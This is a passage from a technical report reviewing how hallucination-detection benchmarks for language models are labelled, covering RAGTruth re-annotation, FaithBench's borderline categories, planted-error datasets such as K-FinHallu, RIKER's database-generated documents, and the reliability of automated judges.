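TRIVIA+ is recent, and researchers still do much of their tuning on an older set, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and gives them to the model along with the request. Its 2,965 prompts consist of 989 everyday questions with three web passages each, 943 news articles to summarise, and 1,033 sets of data and customer reviews to turn into descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) each answered every prompt, producing 17,790 responses in which any hallucinations are organic.

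The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page, marked each hallucinated span, and classed it as either conflicting with the source or baseless, and as either evident or subtle. Two annotators marked each response, which got a third review if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. In the final labels, 43% of all responses and 69% of the business descriptions had at least one marked span.

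*RAGTruth* remains popular partly because there are few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation whose human-marked spans are fine enough to test detectors token by token. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) calibrates its detector, in the sense used here, by setting the threshold on 1,000 RAGTruth examples. *LEMON* (October 2026) uses the published labels for three of its six models unchanged.

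RAGTruth's original labels miss many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier re-annotation of 408 test responses, RAGTruth++, that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The paper also introduces RAGTruth-Enhance, a re-annotation of 2,675 responses, almost the whole test split. Its labels differ from the originals in 1,546 responses (58%), including 676 in which the original annotators had marked nothing. The new labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as hallucinated. If no response moved from hallucinated to clean, prevalence in the test split rose from about 37% to about 62%.

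The re-annotation added 3,540 spans:

| Type of added span | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 39% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another; the response calls it a "common route" |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the response has 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 18% | The source discusses whether a fraternity could sue for defamation; the response treats the matter as settled |
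| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8% | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10% | |

### Mistakes, or a stricter standard?

Some of these are clear mistakes. Niu's definition of an evident conflict explicitly includes wrong numbers and misspelled names, so the annotators should have marked both the passenger and John Doe errors. The numerical and prior-knowledge groups together make up about a third of the added spans.

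Generalisations and inferences make up 56%, and they are harder to judge. The written standard did not obviously change, because Niu and colleagues already counted inferred details as subtle baseless information, along with unsupported statements that might be true. But annotators applying that rule still have to judge whether a statement is an inference or a paraphrase, and the original annotators were probably more lenient. The most likely explanation is therefore a mixture of oversights and a closer reading of the same rule.

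To check the new labels, Yu and colleagues first had a language model audit every response. Where its judgement differed from the original annotation, two team members reviewed the response independently and discussed any disagreement. They report unresolved disputes in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Where the model's judgement matched the original label, the team kept that label. They checked 70 of those 1,129 responses and found more than 98% correct, so at most one was wrong. One error in 70 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%, or almost 90 wrong labels among the 1,129.

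The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of responses the auditor flagged and the number in which the new labels differ from the old. If both counts are exact, the two authors who reviewed the flagged cases never restored an original annotation. That would be remarkable, given how other models have performed on this data. The researchers behind *LEMON* had a model label new responses to RAGTruth prompts, and when they checked a sample, its main error was flagging text that was fine. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three judges examined 176 answers labeled clean in RAGTruth and called 74%, 78% and 98% of them hallucinated. With a gap that wide, at least one of the judges must be wrong about many of the answers. Yu's team also later tested its own detector against the new labels. A re-annotation by people who had seen neither the auditor's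 verdicts nor the original labels would be more convincing.

Even so, the old labels miss real errors, which affects anyone who uses them to set a threshold. When a detector flags an error that the annotators overlooked, the flag counts as a false alarm. In the invented table above, a threshold of 0.6 flagged 16 hallucinated responses and 8 clean ones. If the annotators had missed errors in four of those eight, the true precision would be 0.83 instead of 0.67, and a firm that raised its threshold to remove the apparent false alarms would suppress correct flags.

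### Hallucinations that readers may welcome

A yes-or-no label also has to put borderline cases on one side or the other. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, tried to keep them separate. Their benchmark has 750 summaries, in which ten models each summarised the same 75 passages. The team chose passages for which popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans and sorted them into three categories:

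- Questionable: people may reasonably differ about whether it is a hallucination.
- Benign: it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- Unwanted: it is clearly a hallucination and is not benign.

In the contract example, the sentence about final appeals going to the UK Supreme Court would be benign, and the one about the House of Lords would be unwanted.

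Each summary takes the worst label of any of its spans, with "questionable" ranked as worse than "benign". The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements but did not have to resolve them. First-round agreement was sometimes as low as zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, it was 0.749 for telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third class, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third class and benign counted as consistent. Most of the annotators were specialists reading short passages, so the low figures probably reflect real ambiguity more than carelessness.

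The choice of what to count changes both the hallucination rates and the ranking of the models:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 53% (joint 1st) | 67% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 53% (joint 1st) | 61% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (joint 3rd) | 61% (4th) | 83% (7th) |
| Command-R | 68% (8th) | 84% (10th) | 92% (10th) |

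These models are old, and the rates are high because the team picked difficult cases. But the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries labeled hallucinated is either 48% or 83%, depending on what counts as a hallucination, mainly because the model often added benign material. To score detectors, Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as clean. Many of the benign ones would fail under Chen's guidelines. A firm that calibrated on both benchmarks would be calibrating its detector to both flag and ignore the same kind of sentence.

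Once the categories are merged, a firm can't recover them from the final label. A law firm may not mind a correct remark about the Supreme Court in a client summary, while a hospital may want nothing in a discharge summary that isn't in the patient's notes. They need different labels for the same response, and so perhaps different thresholds. Some benchmarks keep the detail. RAGTruth tags unsupported spans that may be true, and Chen's team said it would release the sentence labels for TRIVIA+. But researchers often discard this detail. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts any RAGTruth answer with a marked span as hallucinated, and acknowledges that this ignores the severity and type of error.

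### Why long sources hide errors from annotators

Suppose a summary of a 40-page contract states that either party can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. An annotator finds a clause on page 12 that says this and marks the sentence as supported. But a schedule on page 38 requires 90 days' notice from the supplier. To catch the error, the annotator would have had to keep reading after finding what looked like proof, and a longer contract leaves more to read. A second annotator who searches for "notice" and stops at page 12 will agree with the first, so comparing their labels, the usual quality check, won't reveal the error. Annotators of long documents can also make the opposite mistake, marking a sentence as unsupported because they stopped looking before they found the support.

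The evidence that this happens in practice is mostly indirect. Chen's team suspects that long sources explain why its trained annotators were right only 77% of the time. In TRIVIA+, the share of responses labelled as hallucinated falls from 40% for sources under 1,000 characters to 28% for those over 5,000. Since other experiments found that models hallucinate more on longer inputs, the fall could mean that annotators missed more hallucinations when sources were long. The mix of material could equally explain it, because TRIVIA+ draws on five older datasets with hallucination rates from 14% to 50%, and its long and short sources probably come from them in different proportions. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports doubts about whether human evaluation of long summaries can be reproduced.

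Many benchmark makers keep their sources short to make annotation easier. Niu's team used only three passages per question in RAGTruth for this reason, and the average RAGTruth source is 381 words, less than a page. Half of the passages in the dataset behind *FaithBench* have between 106 and 380 words, and Bao's team expects longer passages to be harder and more expensive to annotate. The agreement figures for these two benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of how well people would label a 40-page contract.

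For longer texts, teams try to reduce the time annotators spend searching. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators spent most of their time locating evidence in the document, so the researchers gave them tools that pointed to likely passages. Bao's team built a similar tool, which highlights source sentences close in meaning to the selected part of a summary. This makes confirming a claim much quicker, but it helps less when the source words the evidence differently from the summary. Chen's guidelines warn annotators not to rely on highlighted text alone.

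Teams also have more than one person check the labels. For *LongNovel*, two researchers checked summaries and discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. Their agreement ranged from 0.82 for errors in the order of events to 1.00 for wrong numbers, though seeing the hallucinated summaries beside their clean counterparts made the task easier. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, a second annotator reviewed every label, and the annotators then re-examined any label that conflicted with a language model's output.

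Language models can also propose errors for people to accept or reject. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used this method to extend an existing set of human annotations, with the researchers reviewing the model's suggestions themselves. The number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers could not decide whether some of the suggested errors were real.

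## Labels from planted errors and answer keys

Benchmark makers can avoid the slow search for errors in long documents by knowing the answers in advance. They can plant an error in a text that is faithful to its source, or write the documents themselves from a list of facts and check a model's answers against the list.

Both methods produce cheap labels at any length. For calibration, the difficulty is that a detector may score planted errors differently from organic ones.

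### Planting errors in conversations about Korean finance

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, built a benchmark of conversations in which a customer asks an assistant a series of questions and the assistant answers from retrieved passages. They started with a public dataset of Korean financial documents. It pairs questions with answers and with the "clue text", the words in a passage that support each answer. The test set took four steps:

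1. Write a faithful conversation. GPT-4o plays both customer and assistant for four to eight turns. As the assistant, it receives the right passage and the clue text, so it has little reason to make a mistake. A judge model filters out about a quarter of the conversations, and people review and correct the rest.
2. Choose a turn. A language model picks one that suits the intended error, such as an answer full of figures for a wrong number.
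3. Make a small edit. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash changes a few key words or phrases and keeps the structure of the answer.
4. Review the result. Annotators, including two financial experts, check every altered turn and revise it if necessary.

The finished test set has 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated examples. Some edits contradict the passages by changing a figure, dropping a qualifier such as "only", or swapping a financial term for a similar one. Others add an invented detail or make the response answer a slightly different question from the one the customer asked.

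Two types of error need no rewriting. For a false refusal, the researchers replace a good answer with a stock refusal. For a false acceptance, they leave the answer unchanged and swap the passages for similar ones that lack the evidence. The same answer is then faithful with the original passages but hallucinated with the new ones, so a detector can't identify the error from the wording alone. The stock refusal also appears in faithful examples, where the passages don't contain the answer. This is good design, but the false acceptances are still artificial. GPT-4o wrote those answers with the evidence in its context, so they are precise and probably true, whereas a model answering without evidence would more often be vague or wrong.

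A detector's measured sensitivity also depends on which model planted the errors, even when the instructions and conversations are the same. GPT-5, acting as a detector, caught 82% of the irrelevant answers planted by GPT-4o but only 41% of those planted by Gemini. GPT-4o tended to go off topic, whereas Gemini took a nearby fact from the same document. For example, when the customer asked when a regulator would start monitoring preparations for a new rule, Gemini's version gave the date the rule took effect. The set has only 77 irrelevant answers, but GPT-5's average over all five error types also fell, from 85% on GPT-4o's errors to 70% on Gemini's.

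### One altered sentence in a book summary

In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues used a simpler method on longer texts. They took expert-written summaries of book chapters and had GPT-4o alter about half of them, either by adding a sentence of invented information or by rewriting one sentence to contradict the original. The summaries average 505 tokens, so most of each altered summary is still the expert's work.

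Nobody checked the edited summaries against the chapters, because that would have required reading the chapters. The team instead measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Average perplexity fell slightly after the edits, from 18.52 to 18.26, and the team took this as a sign of quality. But they measured only the summaries, so the result can't show whether a new sentence conflicts with its chapter. Perplexity could also have fallen because the new sentences were machine-written, since a sentence by GPT-4o may be more predictable to a language model than the expert's prose around it. Detectors could then use the same kind of shortcut as in *LongNovel*, recognising the writer instead of finding the error.

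If there is such a shortcut, the detectors in the paper didn't exploit it well. The team's detector, trained on this data, reached a balanced accuracy of 67%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 57% without being trained on it.

### Documents written from a database

RIKER, the benchmark in Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025), starts with a database of invented people, companies, properties and amounts. A program puts these into templates to produce leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, varying the tone, order and standard wording. The same people appear across documents, so an agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation. No language model writes the documents, and a program scores the answers against the database.

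About half of the questions ask for a fact from one document, and 40% require combining several documents. The remaining 10% are probes for absent facts. Some ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, with a plausible name taken from the unused part of the same pool. Others ask about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. The correct answer to a probe is "Unknown" or "N/A", and the fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong.

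RIKER uses artificial documents, but the errors occur naturally because the models answer as they normally would. A firm could use the same method to generate leases, run its own assistant on them and get labelled responses without having a lawyer read anything. But the method needs short answers that a program can check, so it couldn't label a two-page summary.

The long inputs also consist of many short documents. A model receives 110 documents at 32,000 tokens and 637 at 200,000, so the average document is about 300 tokens, less than half a page. The task is closer to searching a folder of records than to reading a 40-page contract.

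Roig tested 33 models at the shortest length and 11 at the longest. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig repeated the test with 35 open-weight models and more questions. The table gives fabrication rates for four models that both studies tested at every length. The later study's figures are for the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at which each model was most accurate overall.

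| Model | First study: 32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens | Later study: 32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% / 22.9% / 78.6% | 7.0% / 13.8% / 71.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% / 9.6% / 15.2% | 7.0% / 8.0% / 11.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% / 15.8% / 24.1% | 12.2% / 16.9% / 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4% / 47.1% / 48.9% | 28.7% / 38.8% / 43.3% |

GLM-4.6's rise from 10.2% to 78.6% is the most striking result, and the later study confirms the collapse at 200,000 tokens. The starting point is less reliable, even with certain labels, because the first study's figures at 32,000 tokens rest on only about 88 answers per model. These were apparently 11 probes asked eight times each, so one probe that a model always gets wrong adds nine points. That probably explains Qwen3-Next's odd 40.9%, which fell to 7.0% with more questions. In a separate test with 600 probes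 on a corpus of 128,000 tokens, GLM-4.6 fabricated 9.7% of the time, less than half the 22.9% in the table.

The collapse is also unusual. GLM-4.6's accuracy on facts that were in the documents fell from 94% at the shortest length to 47% at 200,000 tokens, so the model was failing at the whole task. The other three models in the table kept more than three-quarters of their accuracy on those questions.

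In the later study, the lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 3.2% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000. These figures exaggerate the effect of length because the first two are from GLM-4.5, which Roig didn't test at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next, which had the lowest rate at 200,000, rose only from 7.0% to 10.3%.

Finding facts and admitting that they are absent were separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens but fabricated answers to 53% of the probes. Temperature also affected fabrication, and higher settings did not always increase it. Roig compared temperatures for 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and in 48 of them, some setting above zero produced less fabrication than zero. Changing an assistant's temperature can therefore change prevalence, as changing its prompt can.

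Roig claims that a system that fails on RIKER's documents will fail on real ones, but that success on them doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The documents lack the scanning errors, inconsistent formatting and contradictions between sources that an archive of real contracts may contain.

### Training on planted errors and on organic ones

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on planted and organic errors. Their planted examples came from the question-answering part of HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. Their organic examples came from RAGTruth's questions and from TRIVIA+. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a detector on each benchmark separately and tested it on unseen examples from the same benchmark. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

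Part of that gap comes from prevalence. Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, while the published scores imply about 18% for the RAGTruth test responses and 35% for TRIVIA+. F1 depends on prevalence, so to compare the sets fairly we can work out what it would be if half of the responses in each were hallucinated. With sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, precision at that prevalence is

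precision = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

The trained detector's scores on RAGTruth imply *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.087, so its precision would be 0.89 and its F1 0.78. The table shows the same calculation for the other results, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a judge that had instructions but no training examples.

| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth questions (organic) | TRIVIA+ (organic) |
|---|---|---|---|
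| Untrained judge, published F1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Trained detector, published F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Untrained judge, F1 at 50% prevalence | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Trained detector, F1 at 50% prevalence | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

When hallucinations were equally common in both datasets, the untrained judge did as well on RAGTruth's organic errors as on HaluEval's planted ones. Only the trained detector scored almost perfectly on HaluEval. This suggests that HaluEval's errors share something that a detector can learn from examples and that organic errors lack, rather than simply being more blatant. Chen's team also plotted numerical representations of the texts, and HaluEval's hallucinated answers were separate from the clean ones, while organic hallucinations were mixed in with clean ones.

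Training may also have helped more on HaluEval because it supplied 20,000 examples, against 3,224 in TRIVIA+, and its source passages are much shorter. The team also chose the trained detector's thresholds at the original prevalence, which probably makes its recalculated scores on the organic sets slightly too low. Neither point seems enough to explain a gap of more than 0.2.

A gap like this can make a threshold much less effective than expected. In the invented table from the beginning of the report, half of the hallucinated responses scored above 0.8. Suppose the firm had calibrated on planted errors, 95% of which scored above 0.8. It would set its threshold at 0.8 and expect to miss one hallucination in 20, but it would miss one in two.

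### How the label leaks into the text

Suppose a benchmark consists of contract summaries by lawyers, and a language model has rewritten one sentence in half of them. A lawyer writes, "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice," and the model changes this to "Either party may terminate this agreement upon providing 90 days' notice." A detector trained on such examples can learn to associate "upon providing" with the hallucinated label and score well without using the contract. If a law firm then uses the detector on summaries written entirely by one AI assistant, the phrase won't help distinguish right sentences from wrong ones, because the same assistant wrote both.

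One way to check for this is to hide the source documents and score the detector again. If it still does much better than chance, it is inferring the labels from the wording or implausibility of the claims. Planting errors with small edits reduces the problem, and K-FinHallu's swapped passages remove it for one type of error.

The prompt can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on six collections of examples. Most of the methods use a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. In four of the collections, including HaluEval, the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. Comparing the wording of the two answers with a standard measure of text similarity, which uses no hidden states, gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69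 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The comparison behind the 0.98 uses the reference answer, which no deployed detector would have. The published formula also gives one number for each pair of answers and doesn't show how each answer got its own score. So the result supports the claim that HaluEval's labels can be recovered from text, but it doesn't measure how much any particular detector relied on the leak.

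A second experiment, on Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, DRIFT, is more useful. DRIFT trains a small classifier on changes in the hidden states between layers of the model. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format and 0.62 when a model generated the responses freely. The free-generation test removed the answers from the prompt and replaced planted errors with organic ones, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop. The distinction hardly matters to a firm, because its traffic has organic errors and no answer in the prompt.

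### Why the near-chance scores on RAGTruth mean less than they seem to

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat RAGTruth as the realistic test, and most methods did no better there than guessing. DRIFT scored 0.47, and SAPLMA, an older classifier of hidden states, scored 0.46. The researchers conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and call this a ceiling for detection. Their results table contradicts that range, since a method based on how much hidden states vary between repeated answers scored 0.78 and another method scored 0.39.

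The study covers 12 models but tests only one, Llama 3.3 70B, on RAGTruth. RAGTruth's human labels apply to responses written by six older models. New responses from Llama 3.3 would have needed new labels, and the paper describes no such annotation, so the hidden states almost certainly come from Llama 3.3 reading other models' answers. They might show whether Llama 3.3 finds an answer plausible, but they can't show whether the model that wrote it was unsure at the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a model's hidden states reveal its own hallucinations.

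RAGTruth's errors can be detected. Chen's untrained judge, which compared each answer with its source, caught 86% of the hallucinated answers to RAGTruth's questions. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 21% of the clean ones, whereas random guessing would flag both groups at the same rate. The ceiling in *PARALLAX* is therefore a limit of particular methods applied to one model, and doesn't show that organic hallucinations are undetectable.

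The other supposedly realistic collection, HaluBench, has the opposite problem. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 on it, and across all 12 models they averaged 0.88. But text similarity alone scored 0.77, although the researchers say it performs at chance on such data. After training only on HaluEval, DRIFT also scored 0.73 on HaluBench, compared with 0.51 on RAGTruth. HaluBench may therefore share some of HaluEval's giveaways, so these high scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on real traffic.

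### When planting is worth the trouble

Planting is still the practical way to study rare errors. When Cho and colleagues had two models answer K-FinHallu's questions normally, only three of 808 responses were irrelevant, too few to measure anything. If one contract summary in 200 gave the wrong notice period, lawyers would have to check about 20,000 summaries to collect 100 examples, whereas an editor could plant 100 in a day or two.

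The labels can also be more certain than those of annotators, if the editor chooses the errors carefully. Changing 30 days to 90 produces a definite error when the contract has a single notice period, but may not when a schedule on page 38 requires 90 days from the supplier. Instructing a language model to hallucinate is less dependable. Chen's team points out that the model may fail to do so, and that the "clean" half of a planted set may contain unplanted errors that nobody noticed.

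A firm can use planted errors to find out what its detector cannot catch. If the detector misses most of the altered notice periods, the firm has found a weakness before a client does. A high score is less informative, because the detector may have recognised the editing rather than the error. The share of errors in the set also does not show how common errors are in the firm's traffic, because the editor chose it. Cho and colleagues describe their balanced set as a controlled stress test, which is a sensible use for it.

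## Labels from automated judges

An editor who plants an error in a text knows where it is. Finding the mistakes an assistant makes on its own requires comparing each response with its source document, and benchmark makers often use an automated judge for this. The judge can label thousands of legal summaries without a lawyer reading any of them. However, it makes systematic errors, and a small change in its instructions can triple the number of hallucinations it reports.

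### How a judge reaches a verdict

An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) takes an article and a summary and outputs a single score. Vectara describes the original version as a cross-encoder, a model that processes the two texts together rather than converting each to numbers separately and comparing the results. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the leaderboard uses a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, which is more accurate than the publicly downloadable HHEM-2.1-Open.

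Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the downloadable version of HHEM on four collections of summaries with human labels. Its balanced accuracy averaged 66%, against 77% for GPT-4o with the best prompt they tried. It scored 53% on FaithBench, barely better than guessing, but Bao's team had chosen the FaithBench passages using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM.

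A prompted language model can act as a judge without special training. The prompt contains the document, the response and instructions for judging it, and a program turns the model's output into a label. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts against their human labels, and the results varied widely with the wording. GPT-4o labeled 94% of the unfaithful responses as faithful when the prompt asked for a single verdict on the whole response, 53% when it asked for a verdict on each sentence, and 32% with the prompt the team chose. With the same three prompts, it labeled 1%, 12% and 17% of the faithful responses as unfaithful.

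For documents that exceed a classifier's input limit, researchers build a pipeline around it. Mujahid and colleagues used one with five steps:

1. Split the summary into sentences. (Other pipelines have a language model split it into single claims.)
2. For each summary sentence, find the *K* sentences in the document that are closest in meaning, using numerical representations of the text.
3. Add the *w* sentences before and after each of them, which gives *K* snippets.
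4. Score the summary sentence *s* against every snippet with the classifier *M* and keep the highest score: score(*s*) = max over *k* of *M*(*s*, snippet *k*).
5. Average the scores of all the sentences.

The last step can hide a serious error, because one invented sentence among 20 barely lowers the average.

Checking a summary claim by claim doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate either. When Tamber et al. split summaries into claims, HHEM-2.1-Open became more accurate on two of the four collections and less accurate on the other two. GPT-4o's best average was 73% with claims and 77% with whole summaries. One likely reason is that each extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm.

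### How closely the FACTS judges match people

The first version of FACTS Grounding used three judges because language models tend to favour their own writing. Jacovi's team measured this preference at 3.23 percentage points on average. Each judge labels every response and scores a model by the share of its responses that pass. The leaderboard averages the judges' scores.

Averaging reduces favouritism, but it also hides how much the judges disagree. Before the eligibility rule was applied, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of o1-preview's responses to the public prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 65%, and GPT-4o passed 50%. Prevalence in the same 860 responses was therefore 31%, 35% or 50%, depending on the judge. The ranking varied less, with all three judges putting the two o1 models at the bottom, so an average of judges can be good enough to rank models even when it is a poor source of labels.

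The second version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 320 responses. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Source of labels | Unfaithful responses caught, of 68 | Faithful responses failed, of 252 | Share of all responses labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 68 | 0 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 33 | 42 | 23% |
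| GPT-5, revised prompt | 46 | 69 | 36% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 19 | 18 | 12% |

Gemini missed half of the unfaithful responses, but its overall rate is almost right because its false alarms happened to offset its misses. That might be enough for someone who only wants the rate, but calibration needs the right label on each response. The annotators agreed with fewer than half of each judge's "unfaithful" labels. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked, as in RAGTruth, but the paper reports no second reading that would show how many.

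Cheng's team describes the revised prompt as only slightly modified, yet it tripled the share of responses that GPT-5 labelled unfaithful. The prompt change could therefore explain part of the drop in FACTS scores between the two versions. The evidence for choosing these two judges is also weak. They had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful responses), at 65.3 and 65.2, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.9 with the old prompt, and a sample of 320 responses is too small to distinguish scores that close.

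### Showing the judge examples labelled by people

FaithJudge, which Tamber's team built for a second Vectara leaderboard, adds human annotations to the judge model's prompt. When the model judges one of the ten summaries of a FaithBench passage, its prompt includes the other nine, with the spans that annotators marked, the matching parts of the source and the annotators' labels.

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 69% for o3-mini without the examples. It caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean summaries. More examples mainly raised sensitivity, perhaps because models make similar mistakes on the same passage, so an error marked in one summary can help the judge find the same error in another. FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. It reversed the human order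 for six of the 45 pairs of models, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard.

The 84% covers only summaries labelled unwanted or consistent, so it leaves out the borderline cases. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the benign summaries and 57% of the questionable ones. When "benign" was allowed as a separate verdict, the judge gave it to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries. A firm therefore couldn't rely on these labels either to keep benign additions or to remove them. Adding judges didn't help, since a majority vote of four models, including o3-mini, scored 80%.

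FaithJudge needs several labelled summaries of a document before it can label another. This suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but a firm with a new contract would need its lawyers to label some summaries of it first.

### Unsupported, or false?

A judge also needs a criterion. Valjakka and colleagues wrote out two, for an answer *a* and a reference *R*, each giving 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

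- *y*_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim that *R* does not support.
- *y*_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim that *R* contradicts, or at least one specific detail, such as a name or date, that is false.

One of their questions is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". One model added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The other answers in the table are invented for comparison.

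| Answer | *y*_faith | *y*_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

The second answer makes two claims. The reference supports the one about the river. It contains nothing about state capitals, so it neither supports nor contradicts the other claim, which is true. The criteria differ only on answers of this kind, but verbose models produce them often.

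Valjakka's team tested how much this matters in open-domain question answering, where a model answers from memory and researchers usually want to know whether the answer is correct. They had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answer the same 300 questions, drawn from three public datasets, for a total of 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, looking facts up where the reference wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 90% of those (Cohen's kappa 0.808).

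Seven language models then judged the answers twice, first with a prompt to flag any claim the reference answer didn't support, then with a prompt to flag only contradicted or false claims. The table adds up the results for the three answering models. By the human labels, 499 answers were clean and 401 were hallucinated.

| Judge | Flag unsupported claims: false alarms / misses | Flag contradicted or false claims: false alarms / misses |
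|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 / 50 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 / 48 | 95 / 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 / 61 | 51 / 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

With the first prompt, every judge made more false alarms than misses. GPT-5.4 labelled 86% of the answers as hallucinated. With the second prompt, it labelled 48%, close to the annotator's 45%, and its kappa with the annotator rose from 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78, depending on the answering model. Llama-3-8B overcorrected with the second prompt and missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations.

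The first prompt told GPT-5.4 to flag unsupported claims, so its false alarms were not exactly mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instruction more loosely, which brought its judgments closer to labels for factual correctness. That could be a fault for a firm that wants strict faithfulness. The study has no human labels for faithfulness, so it can't show which judge applies that criterion best.

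The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the team tested whether these differences explained the gain. They gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each criterion. Changing the criterion in the short version raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, while adding the decision tree to the factual-correctness prompt raised it only to 0.74. In another test, they took answers that both annotators had called clean and deleted everything except the part that answered the question. With the first prompt, GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate fell from 53% to 23%, so the extra material had caused many of the false positives, but not all.

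Longer answers were harder to judge even with the better prompt. The three judges that agreed most with the human annotator still disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Ninety-six tokens is about 70 words, much shorter than most contract summaries.

Valjakka's team limits its argument to open-domain questions and accepts that faithfulness, which rules out unsupported additions, is often the right target for summaries and for answers from retrieved documents. If a law firm used the factual-correctness prompt, the judge would accept the Supreme Court sentence. It would probably also accept an invented statement that the supplier had insured its warehouse, because the contract doesn't contradict that statement and no public source could disprove it.

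### When the support is spread across a document

The pipeline keeps the highest score, which works when a single passage is enough to check a sentence. In the earlier contract, page 12 gives 30 days' notice and page 38 gives 90 days for the supplier. A summary might correctly state that the supplier must give three times as much notice as the customer, but neither snippet contains both figures. If the sentence scores 0.2 against each snippet, its final score is 0.2 and it looks like a hallucination.

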